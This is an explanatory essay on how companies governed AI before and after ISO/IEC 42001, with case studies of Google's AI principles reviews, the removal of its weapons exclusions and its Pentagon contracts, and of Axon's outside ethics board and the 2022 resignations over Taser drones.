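# How companies governed their own AI before formal standards, and what ISO/IEC 42001 changed

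## What companies built before there was a standard to follow

Corporate AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which a company decides what artificial intelligence (AI) it will build, sell and use. Managers write most of the rules, but Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, found that employees and investors also influence a company from inside, and customers, competitors, journalists and governments from outside. They also argued that a governance measure has no effect on AI systems unless it changes how they are researched and designed, tested, released into production, or operated and monitored.

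From about 2017 to the end of 2023, companies governed their AI largely on their own terms. Privacy and discrimination laws applied to AI much as they did to other software, but few laws dealt with AI specifically. There was also no international standard for managing AI that an auditor could certify a company against until December 2023, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001.

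A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses one, often built by someone else. A developer can retrain a model or decline to release it, while a bank that licenses the same model can decide only where to use it, on whom, and with what human oversight. Large companies often do both. Microsoft, for example, sells AI systems and also uses them in its own offices.

### The forms self-governance took

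The easiest form of governance to adopt was a set of AI principles, a short public statement of what a company's AI should and should not do. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets, 2 from 2014 and 16 from 2018, and a separate count of 84 sets by 2019. Governments and campaign groups wrote many of these, so the figures don't measure company activity alone. The contents varied little, covering transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Agreement on such general terms is easy, since two companies can both promise fairness and still disagree about whether a given hiring tool should exist.

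Some companies went further and set up an internal team or committee of employees to review AI projects before release or use. Microsoft had a committee named Aether that advised its leadership, and Google had a Responsible Innovation team. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), employees on such a body know whom to ask and can get information easily, but management can dissolve the body at any time, and a member who speaks against a profitable product could lose their job.

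An outside ethics board is a group of non-employees whom a company appoints to advise on its AI. Its members are freer to object than employees are, but slower to learn what is going on. A company can make the board's decisions legally binding by contract, though Schuett and colleagues expected few to do so. The only board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI products. The boards at Google and at Axon, a maker of police equipment, could only advise.

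Principles and committees don't change most engineers' daily work. To do that, a few companies wrote policies that turn principles into steps every team must take. Such a policy may require an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of how a system may affect people and society, or a model card, which is a short, fixed-format description of a model and its intended use.

In 2023, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, added a more specialised kind of policy called a frontier safety framework. In it, the developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and commits in advance to what it will do if it finds them. A central part of the framework is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

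In the same year, seven companies jointly gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments, which were public promises about their AI that no law required. One was to carry out red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A few months later, the G7 governments adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) explains that companies can report on how they follow the code through a scheme at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

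In order of date:

- 2016: Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for sharing good practice.
- 2017: Microsoft starts its Aether committee.
- 2018: Google publishes AI principles after a staff revolt. Axon appoints an outside ethics board.
- 2019: Google announces an outside council and disbands it about a week later. OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages. The OECD adopts its AI principles.
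- 2020: IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop selling facial recognition to US police, Amazon at first for one year.
- 2022: Microsoft publishes its company-wide standard. Nine members of Axon's board resign.
- January 2023: The US government releases its AI Risk Management Framework.
- July 2023: Seven companies make their commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework.
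- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI publishes its own frontier safety framework on the same day, the 18th.

### Guidance that nobody could certify against

Companies had official advice in these years. The OECD principles of 2019 had the widest backing, with ICC counting all 38 member countries, the European Union and nine other countries as adherents. But the principles state broad values and leave each government and company to work out how to apply them.

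The most detailed practical advice came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Congress had directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework with industry and others, and the agency released the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies to every stage of an organisation's risk management. The other three can be applied to a particular system at a particular point in its life: map means working out what the system is for and whom it could affect, measure means testing and tracking the risks, and manage means ranking those risks and acting on them. A companion Playbook suggests concrete actions, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" as suit them. That flexibility made the framework easy to adopt, but it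 also means no company can fail it, so a company's claim to use the AI RMF gives customers little assurance. NIST is now revising this first version.

ISO and IEC had also published ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, in 2023, and its title describes it as guidance. This matters for certification, because an auditor goes through a list of requirements and records whether the company meets each one. In the drafting rules of ISO and IEC, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a company can depart from a recommendation without breaking any rule. ISO (2023) presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a document that specifies requirements. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, manages risk and corrects itself, rather than how any one product performs. Shankar and Mills, in *Putting AI Standards into Action*, also distinguish a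 standard written for audit and certification from the AI RMF, which supplies concepts and definitions. Shankar had an interest in the distinction because he directed an institute that offers its own AI certifications, but the distinction is sound. Certification companies saw the market at once, and DNV's *The new ISO/IEC 42001 standard released will increase trust in AI* (2023) welcomed the standard on the day it appeared.

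### Why companies acted without a legal duty

The most visible pressure came from employees. In 2018 the news site Gizmodo reported, based on an anonymous leak, that Google was helping the US Department of Defense classify drone video for a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Management then announced that Google would leave the project and publish principles for similar work in future.

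Such letters often failed, though. Cihon and colleagues record one at Microsoft against bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract, one from hundreds of Amazon employees against selling facial recognition to police, and one from about 6,000 Amazon employees against the use of AI in oil extraction. Management at both companies carried on. The number of signatures alone does not explain the results, since the successful letter at Google had about 3,000. Cihon and colleagues emphasise that AI engineers were hard to hire and replace, which gave them influence that could fade if the labour market changed. This scarcity helps to explain why managers listened at all, but it is less useful for explaining why Google gave way and Amazon did not.

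Shareholders had even less success. Some asked Amazon's board in 2019 to prohibit sales of facial recognition to government agencies, and in 2020 to commission an independent study of the product. Both resolutions failed, and neither would have bound the company. Later in 2020, Amazon's competitor IBM announced that it would stop selling the technology to police, and Amazon and then Microsoft soon followed. IBM's decision may have influenced Amazon's, but mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd were under way at the time, so each company might have acted without the others.

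Customers also pressed companies to govern their AI, though more quietly. *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity* (Ganapini and Butalid, 2025) lists market pressure beside regulation and public opinion as the forces behind company AI governance. A business that signs a multi-year contract and hands over its data wants to know that the supplier's system will not embarrass it. Two suppliers, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in their official filings that products people judged unethical could damage their reputation and finances.

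Companies acted partly out of worry about the technology. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and it reviewed the social effects of each release before deciding on the next.

A company that expects regulation also has several reasons to act before it arrives. Good conduct may persuade legislators that they don't need to regulate. If they do regulate, they may copy what the company already does, and the company will spend less than its rivals on complying because it already has procedures in place. People in Silicon Valley stated the first reason openly. According to an ethnographic study that Green quotes, they routinely described ethics at ethics events as a form of self-regulation needed to keep government out.

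### The charge of ethics washing

Critics think that last motive explains the rest. They accuse companies of ethics washing, which means adopting the language of ethics to calm the public and avoid regulation while changing little. Green argues at length that oversight boards and principles gave nobody the authority to veto a project, and that staff who worked on ethics felt obliged to show that their advice was good for revenue. In 2020 and 2021 Google parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the co-leads of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, a technology central to its business. (Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation; Green and most others describe it as a firing.) Green also relays the account of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where four of the 52 members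 were ethicists. Metzinger had to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, and he says the industry's representatives removed them. That episode is more about lobbying than about how companies govern themselves, but it fits the accusation.

Newer evidence for the charge of ethics washing is weaker than it looks. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and the article that used such words most was an announcement about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included one. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues read this as a narrowing of what the company is willing to discuss, and they may be right. But word counts can't show whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled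 a product, and a company could restrain itself severely in the name of safety. Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, objects to the charge on philosophical grounds. She warns that critics who treat all talk of ethics as a corporate trick throw away the moral reasoning they need to judge between policies, including between self-regulation and law.

Defenders of self-governance say that it is quick and that later laws can build on it. Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, argue that companies can respond to new technology sooner than legislators can and fill the gap "at least in the interim". They cite the review processes, staff training and bias-testing tools at Google, Microsoft and IBM as proof that self-governance has substance. These examples are weaker evidence than they suppose, because a committee can meet for years without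 changing a product. Their argument about speed is stronger. Google's principles were more than five years old when ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, and even ICC, which favours standards, concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with AI development.

Kulothungan and colleagues support the claim about supplying content with the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Biologists had voluntarily halted certain experiments in genetic engineering, and at Asilomar they drew up safety procedures that laboratories around the world adopted. By the time governments introduced rules, many laboratories already complied with them. Green treats the same conference as a warning. In Green's account, the organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and recast a public question as a technical one that only biologists could judge, to convince politicians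 that scientists could govern themselves.

Both accounts can be true. The scientists acted partly from self-interest and still wrote rules that improved laboratory safety, though they chose to leave some subjects out. A company's motive is therefore a poor guide to what its rules made people do, which varies greatly between companies. Five questions reveal most of the differences. They overlap with the design choices that Schuett and colleagues set out for ethics boards, but they apply equally well to a written policy or a promise to a government.

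1. Who decides? A committee may recommend while an executive signs the release, and that executive may also answer for sales.
2. What triggers a review? It may begin at a fixed point, such as before every launch, or only when a team thinks to ask. Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers in schools without first consulting its ethics board about them, and the resignations of 2022 followed.
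3. Can the reviewers stop a product? Few have a formal veto. Those without one can still publish their objections or resign, which works only if the company minds the publicity.
4. Who outside the company can check? Anyone can compare published principles with a finished product. To confirm that a review took place, and what it found, an outsider needs access to the company's records.
5. Who can change the rules? The company that wrote a voluntary commitment can usually rewrite it, and doing so may take a vote of the board of directors, a public notice, or only an edit to a web page.

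## Google: published principles and internal project reviews

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, during a staff revolt over its drone-video work for Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that employees petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai in April and that dozens resigned in May. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. The principles followed within days, according to the news agency AP. Google later said it had begun drafting an ethical charter in 2017, so the protest probably influenced the timing and the passage on weapons more than the rest of the text.

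### Seven objectives and four exclusions

Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. Seven of them were objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. To decide whether a use fit, Google would consider how close the technology came to a harmful use, whether others already offered it, how large its effect would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one.

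Google also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

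Google qualified the first item by adding that where there was a material risk of harm, it would still go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Under that test, a large gain for many people could justify serious harm to a few. The weapons item had no such exception, so benefits could not justify a project that fell under it. But someone still had to decide what a technology's principal purpose was. Software that labels objects in drone video doesn't injure anyone by itself, so a reviewer could have argued either way about whether Project Maven broke the new rule. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

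Even so, the principles seem to have cost Google business. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 2026, credits them with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, 2026).

### How a review worked

Google set up a Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply these general statements to actual projects. The team started with about six full-time employees, and by December Google counted more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, divides a review into four steps: intake, analysis, decision and adjustment.

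At intake, any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also looked through forthcoming research papers and product ideas themselves. They identified which principles applied to each project. In the analysis, they estimated the scale of possible benefits and harms and consulted colleagues who specialised in privacy, security or fairness. They also looked up how Google had decided similar cases, a practice Google compares to case law.

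In the adjustment step, the reviewers recommended technical tests, such as checks for bias, and proposed changes to reduce the risks. They sometimes consulted outside advisers, such as human rights experts. The reviewers then decided whether Google should pursue the project. If the answer might affect several products, a council of senior executives decided instead. A decision by either group could become a precedent for later cases.

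By 2021 the procedure had three tiers, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). The first tier consisted of specialists inside the product teams. The second consisted of the Responsible Innovation team and separate committees for particular businesses, such as health and cloud computing. One committee, made up of four senior Google Cloud executives, reviewed proposals to build custom AI for customers and could decide only unanimously. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of product, research and business executives who handled the hardest cases and set policy across products.

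Google's reviewers could therefore stop a project, a power that few internal review bodies had. The procedure was weaker at identifying which projects needed review. Google encouraged employees to request reviews, but a team that saw nothing wrong with its project might never do so, and the project would then be reviewed only if a reviewer noticed it. The executives at the top of the process also came partly from the business side, so they were weighing harms to outsiders against the company's revenue.

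The comparison with case law is also generous. A court usually publishes its reasons and hears the people its ruling may harm, whereas Google chose a handful of its hundreds of decisions to publish.

### Two reviews from 2019

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* describes two cases in enough detail to follow the reasoning. In the first, a research group had written a paper on text-to-speech. Its system learned once from a large body of recordings and could then adapt to new tasks with much less data and time than older systems, which often needed retraining from scratch for each one.

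The reviewers saw a clear benefit for people who lose their voices through illness or surgery. But someone could also use the method to imitate a real person for fraud, or to get past a voice-activated lock. The reviewers also asked whether the system would reproduce some ages, accents or genders more easily than others. They concluded that the scope for misuse was limited, mainly because the method needed better recordings than a fraudster could simply collect from the internet, and because listeners could still tell the synthetic voice from the real one.

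Google let the group publish the paper but decided not to release the models, or the code for building such models from arbitrary recordings. This is a sensible compromise, since the paper shares the idea but a would-be impostor still has to do the engineering. Both reasons, though, depended on the technology of 2019. Because synthetic voices were improving, a reviewer who relied on the decision as a precedent a few years later would have had to check whether the reasons still held.

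The second case was Cloud AI Hub, an online catalogue where businesses could get ready-made AI components, including trained models. Outside organisations would supply much of the content, and Google could not easily check all of it against the principles. The reviewers worried about abuse, misleading descriptions, and components that could also be used for harm.

During the review, the product team changed its plans. It designed the catalogue so that users could rate models for usefulness and bias, and planned a reputation system to show which contributors had expertise. It also wrote specific terms of service, offered guidance on choosing trustworthy models, and promised to remove problematic content. Google then launched the product.

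Here the review changed the design, which a set of principles cannot do alone. It also moved much of the checking from Google to the catalogue's users, who had less time and expertise for it. Google's account does not show whether the arrangement worked, since it dates from the launch period and gives no figures on how much harmful content appeared or how quickly anyone removed it.

### Products that Google held back

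Google's best-known refusal came in December 2018, when it announced that it would not yet offer a general-purpose face recognition service, meaning one that customers could build into their own software for almost any use. It wanted to work through "important technology and policy questions" first. Google Cloud's product reviewers had proposed the restriction, and the executive council confirmed it and advised the team to focus on narrower products. After several years of consultation, Google Cloud released a tightly restricted service that recognises celebrities, with the council's approval.

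Amazon was selling face recognition to police at the time and continued until 2020, so Google was giving up a market that a competitor was serving. The decision is good evidence that the reviews could override a commercial interest. But it was only a postponement, and Google kept the right to decide when the open questions had been answered.

A less famous case, about lending, better shows how precedents built up. Google had worried since 2017 that AI could make lending less fair. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee considered products for judging creditworthiness and concluded that, with the data and methods available, they could disadvantage people by gender or race. It reaffirmed that view in mid-2020. Meanwhile, the four executives who reviewed custom projects rejected many similar proposals one at a time. Google Cloud eventually turned these decisions into a general policy, pausing all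 custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks. The policy was still in force when Google described it in 2021.

### An outside council that lasted nine days

Everyone who made these decisions worked for Google or its parent company. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the former US diplomat William Burns. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

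Walker said the council would report on whether projects broke Google's principles, and that its reports would "help keep us honest". The council would have no set agenda and no veto. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), AI experts immediately objected to two members. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which made her an awkward choice so soon after Project Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics cited her opposition to LGBTQ rights and the foundation's misinformation on climate change.

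On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement, explaining that it was ending the council because it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The choice of members set off the council's collapse, but any council with this design would have had limited influence. Google selected the members, set their term and wrote the principles they were to use to judge its projects. The council could not block anything, so its influence depended entirely on its reputation, which the row over its membership damaged before the first report. Google continued to consult individual outsiders when its reviewers thought it necessary. These advisers may well have improved particular products, but Google could choose them case by case and had no duty to publish their advice.

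### The ethics researchers and the review of papers

Google's next public crisis was the disputed departure of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from its Ethical AI team, after an argument over a paper on large language models. In its 2021 report, Google described what it changed after "a prominent researcher left", without naming Gebru. It revised its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, and assigned personnel specialists to examine certain sensitive departures. It also more than doubled its employee-retention staff and merged dozens of responsible AI teams into one organisation. Most of these changes concern personnel management. A more consistent review protects researchers from a manager's whim, but the company still decides whether its employees may publish criticism of its products, which is the conflict of interest that the dispute over the paper had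 raised.

In the same year, the executive council allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously" and ruled that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under the principles. For these models, a review no longer depended on a team requesting it.

### How Google removed the exclusions

In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) found from an archived copy that the four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google had removed them by 4 February. By April 2024, the page listing them had already ended with the warning that "this list may evolve".

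Google announced the revision in *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about its annual report on responsible AI. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote the post. They replaced the objectives and exclusions with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention the old promises on weapons and surveillance, and when the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to Fortune (2025).

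Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for the revision. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7, ISO and individual democracies had published frameworks that companies could now draw on. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI. Hassabis and Manyika believed that democracies should win this competition, and that companies and governments should work together on aims including national security.

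The first two reasons don't explain the deletion. A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, but it can still refuse to build a weapon to order. A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't replace a list of forbidden products, because it leaves the choice of products to the company. Only the national security argument bears directly on weapons. Turner disputes it, arguing that even if democracies need military AI, Google could supply it for some uses and refuse others by contract.

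AFP noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. TechCentral's opinion article *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) described the withdrawn promise as one of Google's most important ethical positions.

Google's revised *AI Principles* still mention human rights and international law, but as standards with which human oversight and due diligence should "align". Google now commits to develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. In 2018 a similar test qualified only one item on the list of exclusions, but since 2025 it has also applied to weapons and surveillance. Google's post added that its assessments would consider whether a customer needed custom development or could use widely available technology. This factor, which dates from 2018, favours military customers who want a widely available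 model.

### How reviews work now

Google had also been reorganising the reviews. In a paper on its "AI Responsibility Lifecycle", Google (2024) described four phases, research, design, govern and share, with risk assessment and testing in the last two. A year later, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) adopted the structure of NIST's framework and explained the requirements that a model or application must meet before launch. An application that generates audio or video, for instance, must include a reliable way to mark its output as AI-made. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then examine the test results and remaining risks before they decide on the launch. (The company also holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for some products.)

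Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current arrangement. Launch Review, a forum at Google DeepMind, approves the release of new models. Applications that use the models go through a common launch system, central reviews by risk experts, and further forums for particular kinds of application. Above these, the AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors to discuss the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The council makes recommendations but does not approve launches.

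Google also has a frontier safety framework for its most capable models, with capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Before releasing Gemini 3 in 2025, it tested the model against these thresholds and published the results with its reasons for considering the release safe. It gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent testers, including Apollo Research. This is more outside scrutiny than the text-to-speech paper or Cloud AI Hub is known to have received, though Google still chose the testers and made the final decision.

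Tying reviews to launches is an improvement, because a launch is hard to miss, whereas the earlier procedure relied largely on employees to bring their projects forward. But shortly before launch, the company has already spent its money, and reviewers will naturally ask how to make the product safe enough to release. The committee that rejected credit-scoring products asked whether Google should build them at all. Google's published cases have changed in the same direction. Its 2021 report discussed face recognition and credit scoring, both of which it had held back, while the 2026 case studies of Gemini 3, a browsing agent and a personal assistant all describe products that it launched.

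The status of the principles has also changed. Pichai described them as concrete standards in 2018, but *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) calls them "north star standards". Richardson and King, who run the responsibility work at Google and Google DeepMind, still say that the principles guide business decisions.

### A Pentagon contract without the old rule

In April 2026 Google signed a contract that allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", The Decoder reported, citing The Information. More than 600 employees had asked Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees argued that Google could not find out how the military used a model on a classified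 network, so it could prevent harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, added that if the government asks, Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

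Google says it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to a Chinese account of a BBC report (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, "I am ashamed of my work"). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned the same month over Google's current military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

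If Kirsch is right, the balancing test has a practical problem as well as a moral one, because reviewers who don't know what a customer will do with a model cannot compare the benefits with the risks. A ban on certain uses needs information too, but a company can write the ban into the contract before any use begins and enforce it if it later learns of a breach.

The 2018 list might not have stopped this contract. Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and Google could have argued this to its own reviewers. But opponents of the deal could have cited a specific public promise, and management would have had to explain why it did not apply. Google avoided that argument by removing the promise 14 months earlier. According to Turner, Hassabis told employees that the principles had not changed. Turner replied that a principle is a commitment made in advance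 so that nobody can argue their way out of it later.

Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. So reviews under the balancing test may still stop a project with an obvious military purpose, even though no published rule requires it.

The risk of a staff backlash had been the main protection for the exclusions, and that risk fell. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Competitors had also accepted similar Pentagon terms, so a refusal would have set Google apart. Nothing in the principles made up for the lost pressure, since Google could change them without any outsider's consent, and it did so without public notice beforehand. Publishing them still had some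 value, because journalists could compare the old page with the new one and report the deletion within a day.

Turner had tried to make the next set of rules harder to remove. In spring 2026 he drafted a 25-page framework for government contracts, under which a review body would privately advise Pichai and the company's chief scientist. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. To dissolve the body, management would have to give advance notice and reveal any unresolved breaches. Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner forwarded it to them but says they never returned an assessment. Google signed the contract that April.

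## Axon: an outside ethics board that could advise but not decide

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that about 94% of US police agencies issue, and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. It also sells software that police forces use to store evidence. In April 2018 the company appointed an outside ethics board, which worked for four years before most of its members resigned. The board is a better test of what outsiders can do without a veto than Google's council, which lasted nine days.

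The board began with real-time face recognition, a product Axon had good reason to want. Body cameras were getting cheaper and competition was growing, so Axon was turning to software subscriptions for revenue. Face recognition could help sell those subscriptions, according to MPR News' *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018).

### Access in return for confidentiality

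The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties, policing and public policy. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested and approved later ones. The board's role was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products".

Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some turned the meeting fee down or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, to help staff the board and prepare its report. Barry Friedman, the law professor who directed the centre, was also a board member. The payments to members were small enough that someone with another career could resign without much financial loss.

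Board members had unusual access to Axon. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended meetings, and engineers answered detailed written questions about unreleased products. The board wrote in 2019 that Axon had never refused it information. Axon employees could take concerns to a designated colleague outside the AI team's chain of command, or to a board member who acted as ombudsperson.

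At its first meeting, the board drew up six operating principles, written as commitments from Axon. The company promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain what data its algorithms used and how someone might misuse them. But Axon decided which products raised such concerns, and the principles included no penalty for breaking them.

Members also signed non-disclosure agreements. They could speak freely about Axon's operations and any technology it had made public, but had to keep products in development confidential, even if Axon later dropped them. So the board could not take public credit for persuading the company to abandon a secret project, and outsiders cannot count such cases.

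The agreements put off some of the civil rights advocates Axon had invited, most of whom declined to join. On the day the board first met, about 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups sent it an open letter asking it to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras entirely. They argued that an ethics process was legitimate only if it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. A year later, the board admitted that its membership was less diverse than it should be.

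### The advice against face recognition

Face recognition took up more of the board's time in its first year than any other product. The term covers three techniques here: face detection finds that a face is present, re-identification follows the same face through a video, and face matching compares a face with a database to identify the person. Axon was developing detection and re-identification for software that obscures faces before police release footage. The board supported that work but objected to face matching.

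In June 2019 the board advised that face matching was not reliable enough to be ethically justifiable on body cameras. The technology performed poorly under real conditions, and worse on people of colour, women and the young. The board refused to talk about a single accuracy figure because face matching makes two kinds of error. A false positive can lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous, while a false negative misses someone the police are looking for. Tuning a system to reduce one kind generally produces more of the other. False alarms that would be unacceptable with a most-wanted list might be acceptable in a search for a missing person with dementia.

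The board left open whether face matching on body cameras could ever be acceptable, but it set conditions. The technology would have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. The conditions also included evidence of a real benefit, limits on what a customer could do with the product, and a decision by each jurisdiction through an open, democratic process.

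Smith accepted the recommendation, saying that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* reported. The board had asked for a broader commitment not to develop any face-matching products, either for cameras or for Axon's evidence software.

Axon probably gave up little by making the promise. Smith had already told investors in August 2018 that facial recognition was too inaccurate for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The company might well have waited without any advice. The board added a public explanation and a list of conditions that anyone could use to judge Axon's decision if it later changed its position.

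### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), an account by former board members, describes a review that lasted more than a year. The board concentrated on the use it found most persuasive, in which a drone carries the Taser closer to an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer who is further away may use a gun instead.

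Members designed a pilot programme with strict safeguards. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before an officer could fire it, and the public would eventually see video of each use. Nearly all members wanted the local legislature to approve the programme first. Axon would have to be able to disable the device if a police force misused it. The board then voted eight to four against Axon running the pilot, even if it adopted every safeguard.

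The four members who supported a trial emphasised that US police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough to try the system in a few cities. The eight who opposed it took the chance to save lives seriously but doubted that police would keep to the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, officers almost never pay damages themselves, and some officers dismissed for misconduct find work at another force. Even a well-run pilot could have led to sales to much less careful forces.

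Axon paid for a literature review, which found only three studies that measured how Tasers change the force police use. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% and gun use did not fall, although force declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often when some of them carried Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for the weapon first. Officers in Las Vegas chose the Taser over more serious force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. All three studies were of handheld Tasers, so the case for the drone was plausible but remained a guess.

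### The Uvalde announcement and the resignations

On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced a different plan. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon proposed stationing Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by live video cameras. Fortune (2022) reported that a remote operator would fly the drone at an attacker and could ram him with it if the Taser failed. Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that society needed something better.

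The board had never evaluated drones in schools and had not yet explained its vote to the company. Axon told members about the announcement shortly beforehand. Friedman told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as the operating principles required. Members also thought the idea impractical. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone cannot open a classroom door. (Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.)

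Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected that this time Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and embraced the constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Many also felt the company was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

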